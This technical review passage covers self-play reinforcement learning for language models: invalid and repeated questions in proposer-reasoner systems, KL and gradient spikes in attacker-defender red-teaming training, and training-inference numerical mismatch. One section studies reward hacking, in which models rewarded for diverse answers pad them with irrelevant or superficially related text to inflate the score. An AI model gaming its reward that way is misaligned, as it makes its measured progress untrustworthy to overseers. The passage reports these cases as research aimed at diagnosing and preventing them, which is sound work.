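|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.9 | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.9 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 56.7 |

These are averages over nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. In ablations on the larger model, the mathematics average fell from 71.0 to 68.0 without proposer training, and to 69.1 without either the selection of medium-difficulty questions or the proposer's warm-up. None of the ablations restricted the human-written questions to one role. These questions may help by making the proposer's questions more varied, or by giving the reasoner reliable answers to learn from.

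### New questions with no answer

A new question can still be useless if it has no solution. Li, He and colleagues illustrate growing difficulty with five number-theory questions, one from each round, and two of them have no solution. The first asks for the smallest n such that n² has twice as many divisors as n, which is impossible because twice any whole number is even and a square always has an odd number of divisors. The last requires a certain number to leave a prime remainder when divided by any divisor of n, but 1 is always a divisor and leaves a remainder of 0, which is not prime.

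Li, Huang and colleagues found many invalid questions in R-Zero. GPT-5.6-Sol judged 76.5% of the first round's questions valid, but only 39.5% of the fifth round's. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the difficulty filter, 27.6% were valid. The filter keeps questions that receive conflicting answers, as invalid questions often do.

Their system, R-Quest, checks validity before novelty:

1. Before self-play, the reasoner trains on 1,943 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol has labeled. It learns to solve the valid ones and to answer "INVALID" to the rest.
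2. The reasoner examines each new question nine times. If most of its responses are "INVALID", the proposer receives a negative reward.
3. A frozen copy of the base model compares the question with eight others from the same batch. If any of them sets the same task, the reward is zero.
4. A question that passes both checks earns the usual difficulty reward.

If a fraction p of the batch sets the same task as a question, that question passes the novelty check with probability of about (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%. The check does not compare questions with those from earlier rounds.

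| Version, Qwen3-4B-Base | Best average, rounds 1–5 | Over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 51.6 | 51.9 in round ten, its highest score |
| Validity check only | 51.0 | Mild decline, still above the base model |
| Novelty check only | 50.3 | Late collapse |
| Neither (R-Zero) | 49.1 | 34.6 in round ten |

The base model scored 46.2 on these benchmarks, so ten rounds of R-Zero left it 11.6 points worse than no training.

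### Whether repetition causes the decline

The novelty check alone raised the best score by 1.2 points, so reducing repetition probably helps. *OpenSIR* (2025), a related self-play system, lost accuracy without its diversity reward. But R-Quest still collapsed with the novelty check alone and declined only mildly with the validity check alone, so repetition can't be the main cause of the collapse.

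Results from a stricter novelty check support the same conclusion. When Li, Huang and colleagues compared each question with 16 others instead of eight, the share of the five most common types in round four fell from 30.0% to 16.8%, but mathematics scores were lower throughout. The researchers suggest that the stricter check also rejected harder versions of familiar questions, which the reasoner could still have learned from.

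The evidence that invalid questions harm training is more direct. Li, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,273 questions, of which 507 were invalid, and then trained another copy on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid ones. The first model reached a final average of 46.5 and the second 49.9. Training on the original set was barely better than not training. None of these studies ran a comparable test of repetition, which would use two sets of valid questions with correct answers, one concentrated on a few types and the other spread over many.

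Repetition and invalidity may also have a common cause. An ambiguous question can keep receiving the full difficulty reward however capable the reasoner becomes, so training rewards a proposer for repeating it. The resulting labels are useless. Even on valid questions, R-Zero's majority vote was correct only 2% of the time by round ten, compared with 55% in R-Quest.

It is less certain that R-Quest's filter caused this. In every round, 10% of the reasoner's training data comes from the set that GPT-5.6-Sol labeled, including problems with checked answers. A version with both checks but a frozen validity judge peaked at 49.9, slightly below the version without a validity check. Continued training on the labeled questions may matter more than the filtering.

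### How long "sustained" improvement lasted

| System | Rounds | Reasoner steps in total | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prism | 4 | 80 | 0.000005 |
| R-Diverse | 5 | 75 | 0.000001 |
| R-Few | 10 | 100 | 0.0000005 |
| R-Quest | 10 | 150 | 0.000001 |

R-Diverse improved in each of its five rounds, but R-Zero also improved for three. R-Few ran for ten cycles at half of R-Diverse's learning rate, so its reasoner's cumulative learning rate was smaller than R-Diverse's over five rounds. R-Quest provides the strongest evidence of stability because it scored above R-Zero's best in all ten rounds. It avoided collapse but had nearly stopped improving, since its score in round ten was only 0.3 points above its best in the first five.

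### Whether a model can game a diversity score

Measures of variety based on simple word counts are easy to inflate. Yu and colleagues, who developed R-Few, tracked the variety of two-word sequences in R-Zero's questions. This measure fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps and then recovered. They attribute the recovery to the questions becoming much longer, because longer texts contain more distinct word pairs.

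Embeddings alone don't solve the problem. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model rewarded for both correct and diverse answers learned to give the right answer and then add irrelevant text. When the researchers multiplied the diversity score by the embedding similarity between the answer and the prompt, the model instead added text that was superficially related to the prompt. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar explosion in answer length, which stopped when only correct answers could earn the diversity bonus.

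Those experiments rewarded varied answers, but a proposer could use the same trick. Adding a pointless condition to an old question changes the Python function that R-Diverse compares. GPT-4o might not catch the repeat either, because it sees only the three old questions that the embedding selects. Mishra acknowledges a related weakness in Prism, which uses the same embedding model to reward coverage and to measure it. R-Quest's evidence is more independent, since a frozen base model supplies the reward and GPT-5.6-Sol measures the result by reading the questions without knowing which system wrote them. By that measure, the five most common types made up 24% of R-Quest's questions in round five.

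A diversity score can also miss repetition if it covers too short a period. The Vendi score estimates the number of distinct items in a set. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) computes it for each round's questions as

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise similarities, scaled to sum to 1. Four questions that form two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs, score 2. A proposer that wrote the same varied batch in every round would get a high score each time.

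*SPADE* (2026), in which a proposer designs executable tasks from a collection of documents, checks whether tasks repeat during training. Batches of 24 tasks scored 20.8 for variety early in a 400-step run and 21.0 at the end, and batches drawn from the whole run scored 21.3. If the proposer had kept repeating the same 24 tasks, a batch drawn from the whole run would have contained only about 15 different ones and scored much lower. Without the documents, the tasks collapsed into a single family.

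## KL and gradient spikes when an attacker and a defender are trained together

Adversaries also lose variety in attacker-defender training, where the logs sometimes contain spikes. In one of Tava's runs, the average reference KL reached 2,562 during a single attacker update, but most updates stayed below 3. A handful of tokens probably caused the spikes, which explain little of the lost variety. The run at half the learning rate still lost variety with hardly any spikes, although it also learned more slowly.

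### Three runs from one seed

Tava compared three training arms, each run once for 24 attacker updates from the same untrained models and random seed. In the co-trained arm, both the attacker and the defender learned, with one defender update after every second attacker update. In the frozen arm, only the attacker learned. The half-rate arm was the same as the co-trained arm, except that the attacker's peak learning rate was 0.0001 instead of 0.0002.

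For each update, the attacker writes 1,536 attacks. The software drops groups whose attacks all received the same reward, randomly selects up to 512 of the remaining attacks and trains on them once, in batches of eight. The attacker can therefore take up to 64 optimizer steps before it writes new attacks. Tava logged the average reference KL over each update and the largest gradient norm within it.

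| Arm | Update | Average reference KL | Largest gradient norm | Norm divided by KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1 | 192 | 693 | 3.6 |
| Frozen | 2 | 2,562 | 10,178 | 4.0 |
| Co-trained | 1 | 2.23 | 6.07 | 2.7 |
| Co-trained | 2 | 390 | 1,764 | 4.5 |
| Co-trained | 6 | 46 | 156 | 3.4 |

All other KL readings in the first 12 updates were below 3. KL in the co-trained arm spiked again at update 18, to 979. In the half-rate arm, it stayed at or below 1.2 through update 19 and reached 4.2 at update 20.

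A changing defender can't have caused the early spikes, because the defender's first update came after the attacker's second. Until then, the frozen and co-trained arms had identical settings and the same seed, yet their first readings were 192 and 2.23, respectively. Only the generated texts differed, so chance differences in sampling were apparently enough to produce or avoid a spike. The later spikes in the co-trained arm, at updates 6 and 18, didn't directly follow a change of defender either. In both cases, the attacker had already completed one update without a spike against the new defender.

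The lower learning rate probably helped, but the evidence is weak. In the first 12 updates, 4 of the 24 readings at the full rate were above 3, compared with none of the 12 at half the rate. If every update had a one-in-six chance of a spike regardless of the learning rate, 12 updates in a row would have no spikes about 11% of the time.

### How a few tokens produce a reading in the thousands

Tava estimates KL as e^d − d − 1, where d is the log of the ratio of a token's reference probability to its current probability. Suppose the probabilities of 99 out of 100 tokens haven't changed, and the last token has a d of 12, so its probability has fallen to about 1/163,000 of the reference value. The three common KL estimators then give very different averages over the 100 tokens.

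| Estimator | Value for the changed token | Average over 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| −d | −12 | −0.12 |
| d²/2 | 72 | 0.72 |
| e^d − d − 1 | 162,742 | 1,627 |

An update covers far more than 100 tokens, but the exponential grows so fast that one token can still dominate the average. If attacks average 50 tokens, 512 of them contain about 25,600 tokens, and a single token with a d of 18 would raise the average to about 2,600. By contrast, a true KL of 2,562 per token would require the reference model to give typical tokens a probability of around e^−2562, far smaller than a language model assigns in practice.

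As Tava points out, the estimate is not exact, because the attacks come from the policy at the start of the update. The size of the error is easiest to see in the first update, when the starting policy is also the reference. If b is a token's probability under that policy and c its probability under the current one, the estimate averages

Σ b²/c − 1 − Σ b log(b/c)

The first sum becomes huge when the current policy gives almost no probability to a token that the reference model sometimes produces. Suppose the probability of such a token falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 million, and all other tokens become slightly more likely. The estimate then averages about 1,000, while the true KL from the current policy to the reference is 0.01.

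This could also explain why the spikes were brief. The attacker writes new text for each update, and that text rarely contains the tokens it has just stopped using. The KL reading can therefore return to normal even if the policy hasn't recovered.

The gradient norms fit this account. Across the updates in the table, KL varies by a factor of more than a thousand, but the norm is always between 2.7 and 4.5 times the KL. An abandoned token would produce this pattern, since both its KL estimate and the gradient of the KL penalty grow roughly as e^d. A token with a negative advantage and a sharply rising probability can also cause a very large gradient, but it would add little to the KL estimate. So the KL penalty was probably the main source of the gradient spikes. Five pairs of readings can't prove this, and logging the largest d in each batch would test it better.

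### Why the safeguards did not prevent the spikes

The attacker was trained with ratio clipping at 0.2, gradient clipping at 1.0 and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.005, none of which prevents a policy from reducing a token's probability to almost zero.

Ratio clipping limits the incentive to change a sampled token's own probability by a large factor, but a small relative change in a likely token can nearly eliminate its alternatives. If a token's probability rises from 90% to 99.99%, its ratio is only 1.11, below the clipping limit of 1.2, but the combined probability of its alternatives falls a thousandfold, from 10% to 0.01%. If one of those alternatives occurs elsewhere in the batch in the same context, its KL estimate is 992. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related criticism, arguing that clipping restrains rare tokens too much while allowing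 harmful shifts in common tokens.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, prove a result that shows which tokens are most sensitive. If a token's probability p changes by a small amount δ, the KL between the old and new distributions is at least about

δ² / (2p(1 − p))

Changing a token's probability by half a percentage point produces a KL divergence of at least 0.00005 at a probability of 50%, but about 25 times as much at 99%. Small changes in probability can therefore produce a much larger KL divergence once an attacker has become nearly certain of its next token.

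The KL penalty acts late on abandoned tokens. With a weight of 0.005, its gradient matches that of an advantage of 1 only when a token has fallen to about 1/200 of its reference probability. At a d of 12, its gradient is over 800 times as large as that of an advantage of 1. The penalty sensibly pushes the token's probability back up, but its gradient overwhelms everything else in the batch.

At a gradient norm of 10,178, clipping divides each attack's contribution by about 10,000, so the other attacks in that batch of eight have almost no influence on the update.

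*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) limits the effect of abandoned tokens by multiplying each token's KL estimate by the token's current probability divided by its probability when sampled. If the tokens were sampled from the reference policy, the token with a d of 12 then contributes about 1 instead of 162,742, and the average over 100 tokens falls from 1,627 to 0.01. DeepSeek-AI also excludes responses with a negative advantage when the policy has moved too far from the one that generated them, and found that this stabilized some otherwise unstable runs.

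Experiments with the uncorrected formula have had mixed results. Shah and colleagues found it stable when they added it to the loss, as Tava does. However, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that a model trained with it on Sudoku failed to learn, while one trained with half the square of d learned steadily. That experiment used diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once, and compared whole responses, so the exponent could become much larger. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes the formula's restraining effect as incidental and warns that the formula behaves poorly when KL is high. This could reconcile the results, since the formula may work well until a run starts to go wrong.

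### Variety fell during the quiet updates

Tava measures variety as the average distance between embeddings of attacks written for the same request, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker, so a value of 1 means no change from the untrained attacker. The success rates below are against the untrained defender, so they are comparable between arms.

| Arm | Variety after 12 updates | Variety after 24 updates | Attacks that succeeded, 12 / 24 updates |
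|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% / 67% |
| Co-trained | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% / 84% |
| Half-rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% / 53% |

After 12 updates, the arms with larger spikes had lost more variety. But the timing within each arm doesn't fit a causal link. After its two very large spikes, the frozen arm's variety was 1.07, slightly higher than before training. It fell to 0.496 over the next ten updates, while every KL reading was below 3. In the co-trained arm, variety was 0.915 after the spike at update 2, then rose to a peak of 1.138 at update 7, just after the spike at update 6. It first fell below 0.75 at update 16, two updates before the spike of 979.

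The half-rate arm also lost nearly 30% of its variety, with almost no spikes. Tava therefore rules out large updates as the main cause of the narrowing but leaves open that they helped start it, since a spike could change the attacker in a way that affects variety only later. The frozen defender could also explain the early narrowing in that arm, because the attacker could keep exploiting the same weaknesses. Several more runs with a frozen defender, some with early spikes and some without, would help to separate the two explanations.

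Halving the learning rate seems mostly to have slowed the same process. After 24 updates, the half-rate attacker had about the same cumulative learning rate as a full-rate attacker after 12. Four full-rate runs with a learning defender, including three earlier ones, had variety scores of 0.70, 0.70, 0.76 and 0.89 after 12 updates. The half-rate arm's score of 0.705 after 24 updates is within that range.

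Small updates also did not preserve more variety than co-training with spikes when the arms were compared at similar success rates. When between 50% and 60% of attacks succeeded, average variety was 0.87 in the co-trained arm, 0.71 in the half-rate arm and 0.64 in the frozen arm, although each average includes at most four checkpoints.

Tava's preferred explanation is that the reward counts only success. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole. Training that makes successful attacks more likely would then make the attacker's output less varied, even if each update were small and stable. Tava hasn't tested this by changing the reward.

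### What the stabilized update stabilized

The three earlier runs come from a companion study. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, designed an update with four stabilizers, all of which the later arms also used:

- The loss divides by a constant 300 tokens instead of each attack's length, so that tokens in long attacks don't count for less.
- An update needs at least 64 attacks with a nonzero advantage and uses at most 512.
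- The learning rate rises over the first four optimizer steps.
- Ratio clipping applies throughout the update.

The warm-up matters because every update starts with a new AdamW optimizer that has no gradient history. Without that history, its first step moves nearly every weight by about the full learning rate, even where the gradient is tiny. A warm-up makes these first steps smaller. Halving the learning rate shrinks them further, along with all later steps, which may be one reason the half-rate arm had fewer spikes. Keeping the optimizer's history between updates would be another way to test whether large first steps contribute to the spikes.

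All three companion runs finished their 24 attacker updates with the attackers still working, but variety fell to between 0.61 and 0.63. No run omitted the stabilizers, so the study can't show how much they helped. The later arms show that the stabilizers don't reliably prevent spikes.

The companion study also had a rule to stop a degenerate run if too many attacks were invalid, if success collapsed after having been high, or if six attempts in a row had too little signal for an update. The rule never took effect. It had no limit on KL or gradient norm, so an update like the one with a KL of 2,562 wouldn't have triggered it. Stopping automatically might have been a mistake, since one can infer little about the policy as a whole from that value, but saving a checkpoint and inspecting the tokens responsible would have been useful.

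### GRPO with an attacker in other studies

Two other groups trained separate attackers and defenders with GRPO and came to opposite conclusions about its stability.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that training an attacker and a defender together was stable. They trained four versions of their system for 300 steps with three random seeds each, and the defender remained helpful on harmless requests in every run. This suggests that training was stable, but a model could stay helpful despite brief spikes in KL or gradient norm.

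Bullwinkel and colleagues used much more cautious settings than Tava. Both groups train small sets of added weights, but their learning rate during joint training was 0.000002, a hundredth of Tava's full rate. Their KL weight for the attacker was 0.1, 20 times Tava's. At that weight, the penalty matches an advantage of 1 when a token's probability falls to 1/11 of its reference value, compared with 1/200 in Tava's setup. Their attacker also received graded scores from several judges, which gave it more information than a single success flag would.

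Bullwinkel and colleagues first gave the attacker some training of its own. Without this, they found that the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. The frequency of turns mattered less, and switching roles after every step instead of every ten had little effect on the defender's safety. This doesn't support a general preference for short turns, although ten small steps may already be short enough.

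These runs also lost variety, despite the low learning rate and the stronger penalty. An adaptive entropy bonus helped slightly but was hard to tune. Another method kept token entropy stable, but the attacker's dominant strategy didn't change. Stable entropy therefore doesn't guarantee variety, and neither does stable training overall.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports "pronounced instability" with GRPO. The defender's reward fluctuated and then declined, while two methods that learn from pairs of better and worse responses were stable. All versions used a learning rate of 0.000001 and a KL weight of 0.1, so cautious values for these two settings don't guarantee stability.

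Unreliable scores, rather than GRPO itself, could account for much of GRPO's worse result on one safety benchmark. GRPO needs a numerical score for each response, whereas in the other methods a judge compares two responses directly. When Paulus and colleagues kept one of the stable methods but derived its pairs from separate numerical scores, the share of harmful responses on that benchmark rose from 4.7% to 14.1%, close to GRPO's 14.9%. Unreliable scores don't necessarily explain the fluctuations, and the researchers acknowledge that better settings or rewards might improve GRPO.

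The source of the training text had an even larger effect. In the stable versions, a moving average of recent models generated the text. When the current model generated it instead, the share of harmful responses rose to 19.9%. Paulus and colleagues suggest that averaging keeps each model from adjusting too much to the other's latest changes. Although there is evidence that old rollouts destabilize GRPO, methods based on pairs are less sensitive to text from another policy.

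### Step size and a proposer that received no reward

The Stanford course project *When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?* (2026) shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of the learning rate. Allen and Stäblein trained two copies of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, a proposer and a reasoner. The proposer writes arithmetic problems, each consisting of a set of numbers and a target, and the reasoner must combine the numbers to reach the target. A brute-force search removes problems that have no solution.

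| Run | Proposer's learning rate | KL weight | Proposer's reward | Share of existing problems in the reasoner's batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large steps | 0.00001 | 0.001 | Fixed, for success rates of 5% to 75% | None | About 30 |
| Small steps | 0.0000005 | 0.02 | Fixed, for success rates of 5% to 85% | None | 25 |
| Small steps, graded reward | 0.000001 | 0.02 | Highest at a success rate of 40% | Half | 100 |

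With large steps, the problems became so easy that the reasoner's success rate approached 100%. At 100%, the proposer gets no reward, so it has no signal to make the problems harder again. On 50 test problems with 16 attempts each, the reasoner solved 19 problems at least 12 times and never solved another 19.

The problems were too hard with small steps and the graded reward. Allen and Stäblein conclude that self-play can fail in opposite directions, depending on how aggressively the proposer learns. Both failures occurred, but the runs also differed in their KL weights, rewards and use of existing problems, so the learning rate alone can't explain why one proposer drifted toward easy problems and the other stayed with hard ones.

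The second failure also looks more like a proposer that barely learned than like a collapse. Even after supervised training on about 400,000 examples, a separate proposer wrote solvable problems only about 20% of the time. A software error then removed most of what the self-play proposer could have learned from. The reasoner's batch size had to be a multiple of eight, so the software rounded the number of solvable problems down. If 7 of the proposer's 16 problems were solvable, it discarded all 7.

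As a result, the proposer had a reward signal on only about 29% of steps. If 40% of its problems were solvable, a batch of 16 would contain at least eight solvable problems 28% of the time, which is close to the observed rate. The error also distorted the log, which recorded a success rate of zero whenever no problems remained. The logged success rate averaged 5% over all steps, but 17% on the steps with usable problems. Both are below the target of 40%, but the 5% figure makes the problems look much harder than they were.

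Allen and Stäblein fixed the error by filling incomplete batches with existing problems instead of discarding new ones. The proposer then received regular rewards and its problems came closer to the target difficulty, but the reasoner didn't benefit.

| Training | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 24.4% |
| Small steps | 34.5% |
| Small steps, graded reward, with the error | 51.5% |
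| Small steps, graded reward, error fixed (step 40) | 45.5% |
| Existing problems only (step 80) | 54.7% |

With only 50 test problems and one run per setting, the gap between 51.5% and 45.5% may be due to chance. The run with the error also trained on existing problems, which may explain most of its gain. The large-step run is missing from the table because its test used a shorter response limit.

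The corrected run also collapsed temporarily. Around step 56, the reasoner's reward fell to nearly zero and stayed there for about 25 steps. The reward returned to its earlier level by step 85, but the model had not fully recovered. Near step 99, its success rate on the test problems was 36.2%, down from 45.5% at step 40, and the share of problems it could solve in 16 attempts had fallen from 68% to 62%. A safeguard was supposed to restore an earlier proposer if the current one's output became malformed, but a proposer can keep writing well-formed problems while the reasoner gets worse.

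## Sudden collapse in training without an opponent

Spikes like those in Tava's attacker runs also occur when a single model trains on fixed problems, so a spike during self-play is not necessarily caused by the game. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, traced one series of collapses to a mismatch in the training software. The program that generates rollouts and the program that computes updates assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, even with identical weights. A later controlled experiment confirmed that this mismatch can ruin a run on its own. It is less clear how often that happens at ordinary settings.

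### Four tool-use runs that failed

Liu, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO to solve problems over several turns while calling a tool. Each training step used 64 prompts with 16 responses each and a learning rate of 0.000001. In some runs the optimizer made one update per step on all 1,024 responses, and in others it made four updates on 256 each. All four runs learned steadily for a while, but then the gradient norm exploded and the model collapsed, and the usual fixes didn't help.

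The single-step runs are more informative because their rollouts came from the same weights the optimizer was about to update, so old data can't explain the failure. The clip fraction won't reveal a mismatch in these runs if the trainer computes both probabilities in the importance ratio.

The mismatch depends on the hardware. One measure of it is a KL divergence, estimated by averaging the log of the ratio of the generator's probability to the trainer's across the generated tokens. *LLM-RL Training Stability* (Lu, 2025), a summary of this and related work, gives values of 0.0005 to 0.001 on Nvidia's H20 chips, 0.001 to 0.01 on the L20 and 0.01 to 1 on the A100. A run that collapsed on L20s became stable when it resumed from a checkpoint on H20s. This suggests that the chip mattered, but a restart also changes the random sampling, which was apparently enough to produce or avoid a spike in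 Tava's runs. The mismatch also depends on more than the chip, since switching off one attention optimization greatly reduced it on the A100.

### How rounding errors become a trend

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit format that can represent 2 and 3 but nothing between them. In this format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. Generators produce many responses in parallel, one token at a time, while trainers process whole responses at once, so the two programs add numbers in different orders. Many generators also use lower precision to save time.

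Marek and Ryabinin argue that a consistent error accumulates, whereas errors that canceled out would do little harm. Suppose the trainer gives a certain token a probability of 0.50, the generator gives it 0.51, and every response earns a reward of 1. Because the rewards are equal, there is nothing to learn, but the token appears in 51% of the responses, so the update pulls the trainer toward 0.51. The software then copies the new weights to the generator, which adds its usual error and gives 0.52, so the next update pulls the trainer higher still.

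At a given point in a response, the average update is

E[R · s] = E[R] · E[s] + Cov(R, s)

where R is the reward, s is the gradient of the log-probability of the next token, and the averages are over text from the generator. The covariance carries the information about which tokens lead to success. The first term is the drift, and it is zero only if the two programs agree. GRPO's baseline doesn't remove it. Advantages sum to zero over a whole group, but after a promising opening the average advantage is positive, and after a mistake it is negative.

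In another experiment, Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-1.7B on an arithmetic game with an artificial mismatch. With stored data, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. With fresh data, those rewards were the least stable, and rewards centered on the group average were the most stable. This may help explain why negative advantages were a risk for SPAG, which trained on stored games, but not for SPIRAL, which used fresh ones. Discarding losses, as SPAG did, may therefore be a sensible precaution with stored data but risky with fresh data.

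### A run with no mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the best evidence that mismatch causes collapse. It introduces VeXact, a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit, and compares it with vLLM, a widely used generator. The first comparison used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so clipping could not affect the results.

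With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the vLLM run improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534.

They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The VeXact run held a training reward of about 0.93. The vLLM run fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero by step 1665. Over the first 700 steps, its update KL stayed almost flat and close to VeXact's, and its gradient norm spiked only later, so neither would have given a useful warning. The average difference between the two programs was small, but for some tokens the log-probabilities differed by nearly 1, which is a factor of almost 2.7 in probability. The ranking was the same in runs with two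 other random seeds and with a Llama model.

In that vLLM run, the trainer recalculated the old probabilities for the importance ratio. Using the generator's probabilities instead avoided total collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. The optimizer was improving the trainer's version of the policy, and some of that improvement didn't carry over to the generator's version, which produces the text. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* that the generator's policy is the one to optimize.

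### What a 0.1% difference does to 4,000 tokens

Suppose the trainer gives each generated token a probability 0.1% lower than the generator does. Over 4,000 tokens, the whole response becomes about 55 times less likely under the trainer than under the generator (0.999^4000 ≈ 0.018), although no single token's probability looks wrong.

A difference in one direction is realistic because generated text favors tokens to which the generator assigns more probability than the trainer does. The average log difference is therefore the mismatch KL instead of zero. A response's weight is its probability under the trainer divided by its probability under the generator. If the log differences are independent across tokens and roughly normal, the KL also determines how widely these weights vary.

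| Mismatch KL per token | Typical weight of a 4,000-token response | Effective number of responses out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.67 | 460 |
| 0.0005 | 0.14 | 19 |
| 0.001 | 0.018 | About 1 |

The last column is the effective sample size, which falls when a few responses have most of the weight. The weights must average 1 over all possible responses, so if nearly all of them are tiny, a few rare ones must be very large. Even the best hardware in Lu's summary is in the range of the second and third rows.

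### Correcting each token or the whole response

Importance sampling corrects for a mismatch by weighting the data. With the whole response's weight, the correction is exact on average. If π is the trainer's policy, μ the generator's and f(y) the contribution of response y to the gradient, then

Σ μ(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)] · f(y) = Σ π(y) · f(y)

as Li and Liu (2025) show. This holds as long as the generator can produce every response that the trainer can. The price is variance, which in Li and Liu's analysis can grow like (1 + χ²)^T, where T is the number of tokens and χ² measures the mismatch per token. With a χ² of 0.001 and 4,000 tokens, this factor is about 55. At 8,000 tokens it is nearly 3,000.

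Token-level correction weights each token by its own ratio. At a mismatch KL of 0.001, most of these ratios are between 0.9 and 1.1, so the variance stays low. But the correction doesn't account for the generator also having written everything before and after the token. Li and Liu bound the resulting bias by a quantity proportional to T² times the largest mismatch at any token, where T is the sequence length, so doubling the length can quadruple the bound.

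*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Dang and colleagues, 2025) describes the token-level objective as a first-order approximation to the objective for the whole response. The approximation replaces the product of the per-token ratios with 1 plus the sum of their deviations from 1. For ten tokens with ratios of 0.999, this gives 0.99, which is nearly exact. For 4,000 such tokens, it gives −3, whereas the true value is 0.018.

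Practical methods reduce variance but add some bias. Truncation caps large weights. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* introduced truncated token weights for this purpose. Masking drops data whose weight is too large. Lu reports that masking whole responses worked better than truncating their weights, and that training later exceeded its pre-collapse peak.

Some methods divide the log of a response's weight by its length so that they don't discard long responses just for being long. If one token out of 4,000 is off by a factor of 1,000, though, the average changes by only 0.0017, and the method keeps the response. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead removes the whole response to limit the largest mismatch at any token, because the known guarantees of improvement depend on it. The paper also calls the older T² bounds vacuous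 for long responses. For a response of 4,000 tokens, T² is 16 million, so even a tiny mismatch makes the bound useless.

### Which fixes have held up

Making the training and generation programs agree numerically has the strongest support, though calling this fix "higher precision" is misleading. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, found that switching from the BF16 number format to FP16, which is also 16-bit but rounds more finely, nearly eliminated the mismatch. However, Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator* found that training failed exactly when the two programs used different effective precisions, so raising precision in only one program can do harm. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports greater stability from using a coarse 8-bit format in both.

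Making the training and inference programs agree exactly now slows training less than it did. Lu estimates a slowdown of about 2.4 times for an early version, which vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrated on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) reduced the slowdown to 25% with a 35-billion-parameter model, but found no meaningful gain in reward over 50 steps. That is too short to rule out a later benefit, since the 30-billion-parameter vLLM run above looked healthy for 280 steps. Jiang also cites a run by the company Fireworks in which reward collapsed around step 20, with clipping discarding roughly 45% of the tokens, although the mismatch KL was only about 0.013. A run with matching programs clipped no tokens and stayed stable.

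Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks (experts), are a harder case. A rounding error can change which experts a token goes to, so that the generator and the trainer use different weights for it. Replaying recorded expert choices is worth trying, but the evidence is mixed. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, stabilized their runs by recording the generator's choices and reusing them in the trainer. But *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) tried two forms of replay and got no satisfactory gain in stability. *PR2* (2026) suggests that replaying an older policy's choices may keep gradients from reaching experts that the updated model would use.

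Marek and Ryabinin's method, score centering, removes the drift directly by subtracting the average of s under the generator from each token's gradient. This requires the generator to record the probabilities of its 128 most likely tokens. They tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with the generator at three levels of numerical precision. The table shows accuracy on the training problems.

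| Generator | No correction | Truncated token weights | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 58% | About the same | About the same |
| 4-bit floating-point cache | Collapse within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers, 4-bit integer cache | Below 5% | 12% | 30% |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the VeXact experiment, where a closely related model collapsed with a much milder mismatch. Response length may explain the difference. Marek and Ryabinin used short responses and 800 steps, while the VeXact run allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin deliberately chose severe mismatches as a substitute for long runs with mild ones, so their results are better evidence of the mechanism than of how often ordinary runs fail.

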